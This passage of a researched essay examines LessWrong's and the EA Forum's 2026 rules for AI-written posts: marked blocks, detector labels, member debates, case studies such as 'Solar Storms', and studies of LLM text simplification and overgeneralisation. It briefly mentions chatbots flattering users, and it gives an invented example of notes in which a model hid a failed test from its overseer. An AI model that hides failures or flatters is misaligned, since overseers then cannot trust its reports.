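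One user feared that the rule would make months-old drafts unpublishable, because it would take a long time to work out which sentences came from a model. A moderator replied that the old rules already forbade nearly everything the new ones forbid. The user didn't accept this and left the discussion without giving an example. Both may have had a point, because the old policy forbade many things that moderators had rarely stopped established users from doing.

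### Neel Nanda's objection

Nanda, who drafts many of his posts by dictation, read the definition as covering four of his popular posts. He objected that the rule put many kinds of AI help, involving very different amounts of human work, into a format that he read as "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". He wrote that if the rule had applied when he published those posts, he would have broken it or put them on a personal blog and perhaps shared a link. He proposed that authors choose from a range of tags showing how much a model had contributed.

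Habryka thought a tag would defeat the purpose. If readers know only that a post is half AI-written, they still can't tell which statements about the author's experiences and reactions are real. He suggested that authors who stood behind a heavily edited post could message the moderators before publishing and ask to leave out the blocks. He admitted this would be a nuisance.

He also said he hadn't thought of dictation when he worked on the policy. He considered it a separate use of AI that needed no block if the later editing was light. Nanda said he would be reasonably happy if the rule exempted text "written or dictated by a human" and counted his process as light editing overall, and Habryka agreed. The moderator who announced the rule added that all four posts looked fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of them.

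This solved Nanda's problem but raised another. Habryka had reasoned partly that the posts didn't read like slop to him. A commenter who mostly defended the policy was bothered by the implication that the real test was a detector, "including the one in his head", rather than the test set out in the announcement. The commenter also suspected that Nanda was getting a special rule because he had already proved himself. That is hard to rule out, although another user who dictated drafts to Claude had asked much the same question, and Habryka's answer on transcription applied to both.

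That user was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts and said the cleaned-up transcripts read about as well as their normal writing. They later corrected this, saying that on rereading they had found the transcripts "basically useless" and were rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which hadn't explained difficult ideas in enough detail, and said they had first read the drafts as someone who already understood the subject. They still used the transcripts as an outline but kept almost none of the sentences.

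This is only one case, but it supports Habryka's claim that people misjudge their own AI-assisted drafts. It also shows a problem that marking doesn't address. The author apparently believed and meant what the transcripts contained, but the posts still wouldn't have helped other readers.

### The case that the rule went too far

Another user wrote an essay calling the policy vague, hard to enforce and bad for the quality of posts. The user argued that models save authors time on introductions, conclusions, awkward paragraphs, translation and finding sources. The user thought writers could check that a model's text matched what they meant, and readers could downvote bad posts.

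The essay described the rule as a ban on substantial AI use, which a moderator disputed. The detector doesn't score text inside the blocks, so authors can publish as much marked text as readers will tolerate. Before the announcement, a moderator had described the coming change as a move to a more permissive system.

The system gives authors more freedom than before if they are willing to label AI text. It is stricter for established users who used to publish unmarked AI-edited posts without trouble, because the site now enforces the restriction automatically.

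The essay was right that the original announcement left out translation. The moderators later advised people who aren't fluent in English to write the post in their own language and ask a model for a direct, word-for-word translation without rewriting or embellishment. They say the results usually read well and don't trigger the detectors. But a model still produces the translated text, so the advice conflicts with the ban on any AI text in first submissions. The moderators presumably don't intend the ban to cover translations.

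The essay's evidence on detectors was weaker. It cited a 2025 test in which GPTZero gave long human-written essays an average probability of 14.75 percent of being AI-written. The false positive rate can't be calculated from that average, because it depends on how many essays scored above a site's threshold. If every essay had scored about 15 percent, a site with a threshold of 50 percent would have rejected none of them. It would have rejected 15 in 100 if those 15 had scored close to 100 percent and the rest close to zero, though the average would have been about the same. GPTZero also probably isn't the detector that LessWrong uses.

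The author's most persuasive objection was that the rule puts honest people at a disadvantage. Scrupulous people will avoid AI altogether or label their AI text, putting it in a block that many readers skip. Less scrupulous people will go on using AI without marking it, save time and publish more. The detector limits this advantage only for text it can recognise, so people who disguise AI text well enough can still publish it as a normal post.

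A commenter replied that introductions and conclusions with no content shouldn't exist, so a model that writes them faster doesn't help. They also argued that good prose is a weak but useful sign of good thinking, and that readers would lose that sign if everyone's prose became excellent. They wrote that moderators have "no breathalyzer" for the amount of human thought in a post.

By the end of the discussion, the essay's author had more sympathy for this view. They were willing to keep the rule for users below some karma threshold. They also wanted LessWrong to measure effort directly, for example by tracking how long someone had edited a draft, and proposed an "LLM Free" category that readers could filter for and a ban on AI in comments, where they thought personal contact mattered more.

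### Blocks that readers could not see

Many readers disagreed with the announcement's claim that its blocks were "visually distinct". A block has a header with the model's name, a small closing symbol, and text in a sans-serif typeface instead of LessWrong's usual serif. One reader assumed that only the first sentence was AI-written. Another was about to point out that the announcement broke its own rule by leaving Claude's text unmarked, then noticed the block. A third read the site through a feed reader that dropped the formatting.

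Habryka had made the blocks subtle on purpose, so that curious readers could find out where a passage came from without the label constantly drawing their attention. He thought an obtrusive block would discourage authors from using it and from using AI help at all, which would be bad for the site. He compared a block to a long passage in parentheses and estimated that readers would take five seconds to find the opening and closing marks.

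A reader replied that the block was taller than their browser window, so both marks might be out of view. Gwern had tried the same idea on his own website, marking editors' insertions by switching between serif and sans-serif typefaces, but he often missed the change himself and eventually used a typewriter-style font. The announcement included a game that tested whether readers could spot a character in the other typeface, and one player had to scan the text two or three times to find it. A critic of the design called the feedback close to unanimous, though another commenter noted that people who have no trouble with a design rarely write in to say so.

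Raemon would have made the blocks look like quotations, so that someone skimming wouldn't mistake AI text for the main text. His version fits the reason for the rule better, because the label is meant to keep readers from taking a model's paragraph for the author's own words. But Nanda's reaction shows why Habryka was cautious. Nanda withdrew the word "intrusive" after looking at the examples again, but he still expected to associate the typeface with text that wasn't worth his time.

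Some users thought blocks didn't suit text in which a person and a model had revised each other's sentences many times, because it has no clear boundary between human and AI passages. They suggested more detailed labels or, in one case, marking the human-written sections instead, which would feel less like a punishment. The moderators were considering ways to show readers the prompt and how much a person had edited the output, but worried that a more complicated system would confuse people.

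### Users who wanted a full ban, and users who wanted more AI

Some readers thought the rule was too lenient. One had been unimpressed by all the AI-assisted writing they had seen, including posts by established users, and would have been happy with a total ban, perhaps with exceptions for transcription and machine translation. They could still accept the blocks, because if authors used them without hesitation, this reader would know whom to ignore. Another said that posts labeled by their authors as moderately AI-assisted had always been a waste of time. Someone else cited Jan Kulveit's posts as a counterexample, finding them consistently valuable even though a few sentences sounded AI-written.

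At the other extreme, one user accused the site of "biochauvinism" and asked for a separate section for AI writing. Another wanted models to have their own accounts and gain or lose karma like other users.

Before the announcement, a user raised a more practical objection about alignment research that people carry out largely with AI agents. The user argued that with labels, these researchers would have to produce good work and then also persuade people to read something marked as AI-written. A moderator answered that researchers could use models for as much of the research as they liked, because the restriction was on the write-up, which a human expert could write. The moderator didn't think the models of early 2026 could do useful alignment research by themselves at a low enough cost to change this, and said that if they became able to, the site would have to rethink far more than its labels.

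Other readers worried about the freedom to research with AI. One cared much more about whether a model had supplied a post's facts than about who had written it, and suggested flagging any AI-supplied fact that nobody had checked independently. The example under discussion was a post on solar storms that LessWrong had curated for its mailing list and whose author had used models for research. A moderator defended curating it and said people had talked themselves into believing it was full of errors. After a user reported that an expert had found the post's plasma physics "mostly wrong", the moderator conceded that it probably had more errors than they would have wanted and that curating it may have been a mistake, but still thought the main point held and that critics were wrong to focus on the AI research.

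The new rule would not have caught those errors. If an author rewrites a model's mistaken physics in their own words, the text is human-written, so it needs no label and should pass the detector. Another commenter thought this was no different from relying on a bad search result. That may be true of a single error, but people who trust models too much can pick up errors much faster than they could by searching.

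### Evidence of effects so far

As of early October 2026, LessWrong does not appear to have published how many posts the stricter filter has rejected, how many of those came from approved users, or how many rejections moderators reversed. The advice on translation is the only visible change that clearly came after the announcement, though the ban on the older page may have too.

The available evidence on how readers respond is anecdotal. One commenter reported that posts written entirely inside marked blocks had already received upvotes. Another mostly skipped the blocks and was glad when authors put them in collapsible sections. These reactions are compatible, since readers may upvote an unusually good AI-written post and still learn to skip the typical one.

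## The EA Forum's change from disclosure to automatic labels

Until May 2026 the EA Forum had almost no restrictions on AI writing. An earlier version of the *Guide to norms on the Forum*, by Lizka and other staff, allowed people to use AI to help write posts under their own names. Bots, accounts that post without direct human involvement, had to put "(bot)" in their usernames, and the moderators promised to be very strict with them. Some time after GPT-4 came out in 2023, a user proposed that authors disclose AI help and that somebody occasionally scan the site for AI text. The proposal got no comments and a score of −1. The forum has since tried both ideas, starting with disclosure in May 2026. On 3 July it added public labels based on scans.

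### The argument before the rule

By the end of 2025, users were arguing about whether AI text deserved extra suspicion. In *midtermist12's quick takes*, one user complained that the most upvoted comments on their recent post were about whether AI had written it. They had used AI to develop, structure, draft and revise the post, but had decided at every step what to keep. They had a full-time job and would not have produced the post without AI. They worried that other people with an hour to spare would see this reaction and publish nothing.

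One reply came from the person drafting the forum's new AI rules. This was presumably Toby Tremlett, the forum's product lead, since the commenter mentioned writing its newsletter, which is one of his jobs. He agreed that AI helps people express ideas they otherwise wouldn't have time to write up. But he said that obvious AI text made him and other readers stop reading, because most of what they had seen online was poor, too long or short of ideas. His rough plan was to judge AI posts on their merits, though he was less sure what to do about posts that had valuable content but were tiring to read purely because a model had written them. He thought many AI-written posts would be better as the bullet points their author had typed into the chatbot.

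A ban would therefore have kept some posts by busy people with good ideas off the forum. Without any rule, readers would have had to discover the padding for themselves.

### Nick Laing's poll

On 21 February 2026, Nick Laing's *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* polled forum users on this question. The poll covered only who should write the words of the final copy, not brainstorming, research or the source of the ideas. Users voted on a scale whose midpoint was AI writing half the words. Many explained their votes in the comments, and their positions covered nearly the whole scale.

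| Commenter | How much AI may write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yarrow Bouchard | Not a single sentence | Resents reading AI text passed off as a person's |
| Guy Raveh | Only phrases whose English he is unsure about | If he didn't write the post, why should anyone read it? |
| Nick Laing | About 30% | Beyond this, a person's distinctive voice begins to fade |
| Evander H. | About 80%, later perhaps 70% | Acceptable if the author discloses it and answers for every word |
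| Siobhan Ball | 100%, later unsure | AI helps people whom polished language has shut out, but the slop is out of control |
| Vasco Grilo | All of it, in principle | Only the content matters |

People who comment on a poll probably hold stronger views than those who only vote, so the table shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

The question was also ambiguous, as Laing acknowledged. "Half the words" could describe a human draft that a model had heavily edited, or a model's draft that a person had half rewritten. Another user, Brad West, pointed out that some voters might be describing their own habits and others the rule they wanted for everyone. He worried that this would make the forum look more hostile to AI drafting than it was. Grilo, for example, was happy for AI to write whole posts, but it had written practically none of the words in his own. Other voters disagreed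 about whether to judge current models or imagine better ones. One had assumed that the AI text would be excellent, but said that AI writing currently put him off.

### Disclosure at the top of the post

The day after the poll opened, Morgan Fairless (2026) argued in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* that authors should state prominently, at the start, how they had used AI. Many people in effective altruism already say how long they spent on a piece of research and how deep they went. Fairless, a researcher at the charity incubator AIM, thought a note on AI use would likewise help readers decide how sceptical to be. Commenters suggested building the disclosure into the site as a dropdown menu or a checkbox.

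Tremlett announced the first version of the forum's policy on 7 May 2026. It still allowed AI help, but according to the updated version of Lizka's guide, an author had to add a note at the top if AI-generated text made up more than 10 percent of the final post. The moderators also gave examples of good practice, such as working back and forth with a model to turn notes into a finished essay, and examples of the padded posts they wanted to see less often.

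The 10 percent limit had the same problem as the poll. An author who has reworked a model's draft sentence by sentence can't easily say what percentage of it is still AI text.

The moderators soon found that people who hadn't used AI to write were adding disclosures anyway, while people posting low-effort AI writing were claiming to have edited it substantially. Readers therefore couldn't learn much from a disclosure, because it might come from someone who had asked a chatbot one question or from someone who had pasted in a chatbot's essay and claimed to have collaborated on it.

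The first mistake is easy to make. Fairless's own post opened with a note that Claude and Grammarly had done a light copyedit. Including the note is good practice by Fairless's standard, but the copyedit was probably well under the 10 percent limit. The site may have added to the confusion. At the top of the editor, every author saw a message about the limit that could be mistaken for a verdict on the draft. After one user seemed to read it that way, a staff member explained that the message was unrelated to the post's text and promised to reword it. The forum was running posts through Pangram by then, but only for staff use.

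The second mistake is harder to prevent with better wording, because readers most needed disclosures from the people who had the least reason to be accurate or knew the least about what careful editing involves.

### Four labels in place of the author's word

Since 3 July 2026 the forum has scanned every post and automatically applied labels in four bands, based on how much of the text appears to be AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries to reduce the risk of labelling human writing as AI-written, accepting that the system would miss some AI text. Authors can dispute a label. Comments and quick takes, which are short informal posts, don't get labels.

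Automatic labeling is much milder than LessWrong's rule, because a post with a high score gets a label but can still be published. A mistake also does less damage, because people can still read a wrongly labeled post while the moderators look into it.

The band boundaries are cautious, so a post in a low band wasn't necessarily written by a person. Each label also covers a whole post, so readers can learn more about which parts a model wrote from LessWrong's marked blocks, provided authors use them honestly.

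Letting authors dispute labels could bring back some of the problems with disclosure. An author who disputes a label will presumably say they did most of the writing, as authors of low-effort posts said under the first version. The moderators would then have to judge that claim, though only for disputed posts.

Exempting comments makes technical sense because short texts give detectors less to analyze. But it means readers still depend on commenters to disclose AI use, and an exchange under Laing's poll shows why that disclosure matters. Evander H. posted a comment that they said was drafted with Claude. It described AI as "just an efficiency tool" and words as a "delivery mechanism". Laing asked whether Evander really believed that, or whether the AI had shifted their view slightly. Evander replied in their own words that there were more aspects to it and that they had been "wrong and influenced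 by Claude". Laing asked because he knew Claude had helped draft the comment.

### Ghostwriters, word processors and calculators

Readers have practical and personal reasons for wanting to know whose words they are reading. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime forum user, said he hated writing a careful reply to a post's arguments and then learning that the author hadn't meant them and hadn't checked the AI's output properly. Laing wanted to hear from the people themselves. He feared that one person's bot would write a post, another person's bot would answer it, and the two people might read the exchange later.

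The other side cares mainly about the ideas. One commenter said a birthday card loses something if a model writes it, but he read forum posts for their content. Michael St Jules, who assesses grant applications, could imagine preferring an AI-written post if the alternative was no post, a worse one, or one that took far more of the author's time. He suggested allowing posts written entirely by AI, using votes and limits on heavily downvoted users to catch the bad ones, and tracking the effect on the forum. But he preferred applicants to write their own grant applications, because a grant is partly a bet on the applicant's ability, and when a model has done all the writing, he can't easily tell whether the applicant did the thinking.

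His two answers are compatible, because an assessor needs to know what the applicant can do, while a forum reader often just wants to know whether a claim is true. But forum readers also judge people when they decide whose next post to open, whom to believe about an experiment they can't rerun, and sometimes whom to hire. In those decisions, they are closer to the assessor's position.

Several voters compared AI drafting to human ghostwriting but drew different conclusions. A user called huw would accept a draft from an AI or a ghostwriter if he reviewed every word and worked hard to put it in his own voice, but as a reader he found undisguised examples of both disturbing. Another voter refused to use AI because he considered it equivalent to having someone else write for him. Laing agreed that AI drafting and ghostwriting were similar in many ways.

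The comparison shows that the objection to borrowed words is older than chatbots, but it can't settle whether to label AI text, because people disagree about ghostwriting too. Few people would hire a ghostwriter for a forum post, since it costs money and takes days, but a model now writes the text cheaply in seconds. A good ghostwriter also asks what the client means, whereas a model fills any gaps with something plausible. Laing described a French Canadian acquaintance who had been too nervous to post in English and now gives a model his bullet points. The acquaintance then has to check that the draft still makes his arguments, because the model often adds slightly different ones.

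A critic of Fairless wrote that asking authors to disclose AI use was like asking whether they had used Microsoft Word or a typewriter, since the author is responsible for the accuracy of the claims either way. Fairless agreed that disclosing a dictionary would be ridiculous, but compared a model to a calculator that makes random errors, and argued that anyone who used one for 80 pages of calculations ought to check every result, which many people wouldn't do. The calculator seems the better comparison for research because a model, unlike a word processor, adds claims to a document. Readers who know that an author used a model can check more carefully where models tend to make mistakes.

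### Whether a label makes readers prejudge a post

midtermist12 accepted that readers could use signs of AI to decide what to skip. Their complaint was about people who had read a post and then counted its faults more heavily because they suspected a model. They compared this to a judge who lowers the standard of proof for a defendant from a group with a high crime rate, and called it "essentially pure prejudice".

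A commenter answered with two examples. Suppose an essay is set in Comic Sans, a typeface that serious writers tend to avoid. You might expect a poor essay, but once you have read it, the typeface has nothing more to tell you. Now suppose you learn that a psychology paper is by someone known for faking data. You should stay suspicious after reading it as carefully as you normally would, because reading doesn't reveal whether the data are real. In terms of probability, midtermist12's rule requires that

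P(good | what the reader saw, AI wrote it) = P(good | what the reader saw)

An AI label is useful only if it gives readers relevant information that they wouldn't get from reading the post. It could do so if AI text has faults that readers tend to miss, such as an invented source or a confident statement that the author never considered. The label's value therefore depends on how thoroughly someone reads. A person who has rerun the experiment and checked the references can ignore it, but most people who vote on a forum post have done neither.

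Others thought the courtroom was the wrong model. They argued that courts demand strong proof because a wrongful conviction is terrible, whereas wrongly dismissing a decent post does little harm, and that strangers can easily create new accounts and text. midtermist12 conceded that the effort of writing used to discourage bad posts, because an author who wasted readers' time also wasted their own, but still wanted the moderators to moderate lightly.

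The forum's labels help readers decide whether to read a post, a decision that midtermist12 thought they could fairly base on signs of AI. But readers who go on to vote have already seen the label, so it may also influence their votes.

### A call to delete AI posts

After the labels appeared, a daily reader complained that the page listing all posts was full of long, complicated ones by brand-new users, most with a single vote. There might be 15 to 20 new posts in a day. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but said posts like these usually turned out to be fully AI-generated, with no apparent human thought behind them. Some seemed to come from bots that had signed up by themselves. Pangram had already flagged many of the posts, so the reader asked the moderators to delete them, or at least to show the flag in the list so people could skip them without opening them.

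One of the reader's examples was *From AI Tool to Being?*, which proposes that an artificial identity might emerge when a system connects its memories into a continuing story about itself. It sets out six levels of evidence for this. In a note, the author states that the hypothesis, framework and arguments are their own, that an AI assistant helped structure, translate and edit the text, and that they reviewed the final version and take responsibility for it.

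The post only partly fits that note. It contains small grammatical slips, such as "a AI tool", which models rarely make, so a person probably did work on the wording. But its table of six levels has a "Diagnostic question" column that contains no questions, which a careful reviewer would probably have noticed. Neither detail shows who had the ideas. A commenter who skimmed this post and others on the list couldn't see why the forum should discourage these posts.

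That commenter worked more than 60 hours a week and often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. They felt increasingly alienated from a community they had belonged to for about six years. A newcomer thanked them for speaking up. The daily reader replied that they wanted stricter rules because AI posts were drowning out newcomers.

Another user thought karma should determine which posts get read. In this user's view, a post that is hard to assess does little harm because it will get few votes and therefore few readers. Readers could also look at the label, estimated reading time, automatic summary and author's record, or have a language model pick out posts worth checking.

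This works for people who read only what others have already upvoted. But a new post gets its first karma from the few people who look through the unsorted list, and the AI posts wear those readers out. If they give up, good posts by unknown authors will stay at one vote alongside the bad ones. One user had already stopped clicking on most posts below 15 karma, which ruled out more than half of their front page.

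The head of the team responsible for the forum was unsure whether any clear rule against AI-written posts would work. They cited one good use of AI, a post on animal welfare technology whose two authors had dictated their detailed thoughts to a model and had it write them up. The team sometimes moves poor posts, including AI slop, off the front page, but decides case by case. That takes staff time, and a former head of the team said the forum had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff in 2026.

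As of early October 2026, the forum does not appear to have published how many posts fall into each band, how many authors have disputed their labels, or how much karma posts in each band receive. Researchers could test whether readers prejudge labelled posts by comparing the karma of posts that scored just above a boundary between bands with that of posts just below it. The wording of these posts should be about equally machine-like, so a clear gap in karma would probably come from the label. Average karma alone wouldn't show this, since the labelled posts may be worse. The test would work best on posts from the first weeks, before authors learned to use a detector to edit their drafts into a lower band.

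## Researchers who draft with AI, and whether it makes research clearer

The forums' rules and labels mostly concern who worded a post. Researchers who draft with models hope to make their work easier to understand, or to publish work they would otherwise not have time to write up. The evidence on whether this works comes from a few researchers' accounts of their own methods and two larger studies, neither of which used forum posts.

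### Why good explanations are scarce

Early users of the Alignment Forum wanted explanations of existing research almost as often as new results, but few people are well placed to write those explanations. Most people who understand the research thoroughly enough to explain it are busy with their own projects, which probably earn them more credit, and they tend to forget which steps once confused them. Much of the source material is also long and informal. Kulveit (2024) wrote *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* to give readers something they could absorb and use within half an hour, without reading hundreds of pages of chatbot conversations.

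Senior researchers sometimes solve this problem by having someone else do the writing. A commenter on EA Forum's AI policy said they talk a topic through with junior colleagues who understand it well, and who then turn the conversation into a readable article. The commenter saw no reason to treat a model differently. One difference is that the junior researcher learns the subject and may be able to explain the next paper alone.

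Speed is the main attraction of using a model. Another commenter on the same policy found that several rounds of drafting and feedback with a chatbot conveyed their ideas well and took much less time than writing alone. The LessWrong user who relied heavily on Claude valued it for translating their thoughts into "normal speak", much as a non-native speaker might. In the same discussion, the commenter who wanted to get good ideas "out of the drafts folder" hoped that AI would also keep some bad ones there. A model told not to flatter might persuade a weak researcher to rethink a post or drop it. When models do flatter, the results can be very bad, as with the theories that new users have developed with chatbots.

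Nick Laing said he had yet to see a brilliant article that he thought someone had written by going back and forth with a model, and that he would give up some good contributions to keep human voices on the EA Forum. Another user asked, as a challenge, which post with more than, say, 200 karma had involved the most AI.

### A post credited to Claude

Kulveit's post is a good candidate, although he published it on LessWrong, on 26 December 2024. It has 276 points on the site's *AI Psychology* page. The post describes a chatbot as three layers. The surface layer gives stock responses to certain words. The character layer keeps the chatbot's personality consistent, much as Gandalf's is throughout *The Lord of the Rings*. The deepest layer predicts text and can imitate almost anyone.

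According to a note at the end, Kulveit described the three-layer model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet helped him express and refine it in conversation, and Claude 3 Opus came up with some of the examples. He wrote that he had tried to force his understanding into a simple form "and make Claude write it down". He didn't mention how much he edited the result, but the commenter who cited the post as a success guessed that he had edited very little, because he had contributed so much during the conversation.

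The post seems to have explained its idea well. One reviewer had sent it to at least half a dozen people outside LessWrong who wanted a practical understanding of language models, which was more people than they had sent any other LessWrong post of the period. Kulveit was still recommending it a year later, though he found that people often confused its idea with an older one. None of this shows how much Claude helped, since the idea might have spread just as well in Kulveit's own prose.

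The examples need more caution because Claude 3 Opus invented some of them, and the note doesn't identify which. In one of the examples, a user who feels low gets a stock reply about seeking help, then says more and gets a thoughtful philosophical answer. The examples illustrate the theory well, but a reader could easily mistake them for records of how chatbots behave, which would be evidence for it. Kulveit himself warned that nobody has the tools to verify this kind of psychological model.

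### Two authors who dictate

Neel Nanda's dictation method leaves the model less to invent, because he dictates a full draft first. As he dictates, he rewords things, changes his mind, adds to earlier sections and leaves himself reminders, and the model cleans this up. He then edits the result, lightly for some posts and heavily for others. One of the four popular posts he made this way is a guide for people who want to do his kind of research, so it is close to a distillation. But Nanda is well known in the field, so many newcomers would probably have read the guide however he had written it.

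The other LessWrong user who dictated drafts used nearly the same method with Claude, and later replaced almost every sentence by hand. Before recommending the method, they had looked for the usual faults and noticed no chatbot phrases and no points that Claude had added or left out. They thought their dictation was detailed enough that Claude had no gaps to fill. After finding that the drafts made sense only to someone who already knew the subject, they concluded that dictation suits notes to oneself better than writing for a wider audience.

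Their checks could show whether Claude had kept their meaning, but not whether a stranger would understand it. To find that out, an author could ask one intended reader to read a draft and explain it back.

All these reports come from people who chose to use the method. Researchers who like the results tend to mention them, while those who give up usually write without AI or publish nothing. Suppose 100 researchers try AI drafting and 90 abandon it. If all 10 who succeed talk about it but only 9 of the others do, readers will hear of 10 successes and 9 failures, even though 90% of the attempts failed. The dictating user's failure is public only because they later corrected their own comment.

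These cases also lack a version of the same post written without a model. One commenter on the EA Forum's policy did share such a version, but of a short story. They wrote a complete draft, had Claude redraft it, combined the best parts of both, and shared the original so that readers could say which they preferred. They found models more useful for fiction than for other writing, and least likely to help when they needed to convey exactly how sure they were of something, which research posts often need to do.

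### A randomised test of simplified texts

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, tested whether a model's rewriting helps readers understand expert texts. They recruited 4,563 people and chose 31 short excerpts from six subject areas. Before seeing the simplified versions, they wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions for each excerpt. They randomly assigned participants to read the original, a version that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had simplified, or both. Some participants could look back at the text while answering and others couldn't.

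| Texts | Gain from reading the simplified version, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All six areas | 3.9 (from 44.3% to 48.2% correct) |
| Biomedical papers | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |

The overall gain was about the same for people who couldn't look back at the text. Gains tended to be larger on questions that most readers of the original got wrong, and were between 28 and 38 points on three questions about biomedical papers. This is a substantial benefit for someone reading a difficult scientific text on an unfamiliar subject.

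The benefit for alignment research is less certain. The closest subject area is aerospace and computer science, where the gain was 3.8 points. For biomedical papers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8.7 to 20.6 points, or about 6 points on either side of the estimate. If the 3.8-point estimate is similarly uncertain, the true gain could be zero.

The researchers also excluded people educated in the subject they would be reading about, and people who neither spoke English natively nor used it as a primary language. The results therefore apply best to newcomers who read English comfortably. They don't show whether simplification helps experienced forum users or the non-native readers who might need it most. The researchers work for Google and were testing a Google model, though random assignment and fixed questions limit how much this could have affected the scores.

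Participants also felt more confident in their answers after reading the simplified texts, by 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Confidence rose clearly in more subject areas than accuracy did, so some readers may have felt surer without understanding much more.

Gemini worked from a finished article, whereas Kulveit and Nanda started from spoken or half-formed ideas. The researchers had also refined its prompt over 824 rounds, using other models to score each rewrite for readability and faithfulness to the original. An author who asks a chatbot to make a draft clearer doesn't have these checks.

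### How editing can strengthen a claim

A multiple-choice test can miss a lost qualification if no question covers it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for such losses directly by comparing 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

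These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may be wrong for the models researchers use in late 2026. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may not have gone away.

An invented example shows how this could happen in an alignment post. The author's notes read:

> In two of five runs, the model hid a failed test from its overseer. We changed the prompt after the third run, which may explain it.

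A model asked to improve the flow might write:

> Our experiments show that language models often hide failed tests from their overseers, although prompt design may play a role.

The second version changes "two of five" to "often" and one model to language models in general. It still reads smoothly, and an author skimming it would recognise their own finding. With only five runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate stretches from about 5 to 85 percent, which readers can work out only from the first version. The second version also omits that the prompt changed partway through, so a critic wouldn't know to ask which runs came before the change.

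The original was already clear, so the edit made it little clearer. An author can catch lost or altered details by checking the draft against every number and qualification in the notes. This takes a few minutes for a short post but much longer for a paper, and asking the model to be accurate doesn't replace it.

Even the scoring system that Guidroz and colleagues built to keep rewrites faithful might have accepted this edit. Their formula was

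score = average readability − average error

with readability on a scale from 1 to 10. Each text's error score was the sum of the weights of its errors, divided by 10. If the system counted "often" as a loss of detail (weight 1) and a significant distortion (weight 3), the penalty would be 0.4. A rewrite that gained one point for readability would still come out ahead. The researchers chose the weights by judgement for general web texts, and someone summarising experiments would probably want a much heavier penalty.

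### The dispute over "Solar Storms"

A model's mistakes can also reach readers in a person's own prose, as they did in *Solar Storms* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user Croissanthology that LessWrong curated. It argued that a severe solar storm could wreck the large transformers that power grids depend on, and that a fairly cheap device would protect them. Croissanthology thanked Claude Opus 4.6 for "a lot" of the research, and one defender said a model had written almost none of the text. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) carried a narrated version.

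Readers then found errors, some of them easy to check.

| What the post claimed | What readers pointed out | What the author did |
|---|---|---|
| A diagram by Gemini showed how a storm affects electric currents high above the Earth | It drew the Earth's magnetic field as a sphere and put currents from near the poles close to the equator | Tried to get it fixed, then left it in with a warning |
| Only one working satellite between the Earth and the sun could measure the direction of a storm's magnetic field | There are several relevant satellites there | Left it in |
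| That direction is a coin flip | It depends on structures that scientists can track | Left it in |
| With over 3,000 utilities, the US had no authority that could order lines disconnected in time | Eight grid operators cover most of the country and manage the grid in real time | Corrected it |
| Theft of intellectual property by China costs Americans over $225 billion a year | The figure covers theft by all countries | Deleted it |

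The objection about the coin flip is less clear-cut than the others, because scientists can know what causes something and still find it hard to predict. Jeffrey Heninger, who had worked on fusion energy, gave the harshest verdict, that the plasma physics was "mostly wrong", after consulting Jason Derr, a friend who studies plasma in space. Heninger agreed that solar activity can seriously affect power grids. Other parts of the post looked suspicious to him, but he and Derr weren't experts on them, so their criticism leaves the argument about transformers largely untested.

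Gwern thought the errors discredited the whole process. He couldn't tell which claims the author had checked, and checking them all would take as much work as writing the post from scratch, so he considered the post worthless except perhaps for its links. He thought correcting individual mistakes didn't help, because readers had found them only in the places that were easiest to check. He also mistook the $225 billion for worldwide losses, when it covers losses to Americans. He accepted the correction but pointed out that the figure was still too high for China alone.

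The defender found Gwern's conclusion excessive. Many posts take their facts from newspaper articles that the author hasn't checked, and the defender expected leading models to be slightly safer sources. The defender also doubted that Gwern had learned nothing from the post, which reported, for example, that a 2003 storm disabled 12 transformers in South Africa. Another reader answered that newspapers have fact-checkers and reputations to protect, and that readers roughly know how a news story can mislead them. This reader generally ignored claims researched with a model because checking which were true took too long.

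The newspaper comparison works for a single fact but is weaker for a long explanation in an unfamiliar field, where an author has to judge which sources agree and which details matter. Croissanthology knew almost nothing about the subject at the start. They doubted that using Google would have led to fewer errors, and said their mistake was not asking any experts. They had run the post through several AI fact-checkers, which evidently missed a lot.

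The confident prose may have made matters worse. One reader had assumed the author was an expert and saw no sign otherwise except the thanks to Claude at the end. Croissanthology then added a disclaimer at the top mentioning "LLM-use for much of the research". Another reader pointed out that this phrase could describe either an expert who had used a model to fill in details or a beginner who couldn't have spotted a huge mistake.

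A commenter on LessWrong's 2026 rule cited *Solar Storms* and suggested asking whether an author can defend each claim without a model's help. Croissanthology could probably have defended some of the post's claims but, by their own account, not the physics. They promised a new version checked by experts. The post still contains the coin-flip claim, under a note that the author will consult academics and edit it.

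## What happened to scientific preprints when good prose became cheap

One reader of *Solar Storms* thought its author was an expert, partly because the prose sounded confident. People who write well about a subject have usually thought about it, so readers short of time treat good writing as a sign of careful thought. Seth Herd, a commenter in the debate over LessWrong's 2026 rule, warned that readers would lose this sign if everyone's prose became excellent.

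His opponent pointed out that this was in tension with Herd's other claim, that making a post sound better without making it better doesn't usually earn upvotes on LessWrong. Herd replied that as long as people do the writing, posts that sound better usually are better. Neither had data. Scientific preprints provide some, because there are millions of them and journals later accept or reject many.

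### How the sign weakens

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, 200 of them careful. Before AI drafting, 80 percent of the careful posts and 20 percent of the careless ones read well. AI drafting raises these shares to 95 and 85 percent. All these numbers are invented.

| | Careful posts that read well | Careless posts that read well | Chance that a well-written post is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
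| Before | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% |
| After | 190 of 200 | 680 of 800 | 22% |

A post picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being careful, so good writing now tells a reader almost nothing. What matters is the ratio between the two shares:

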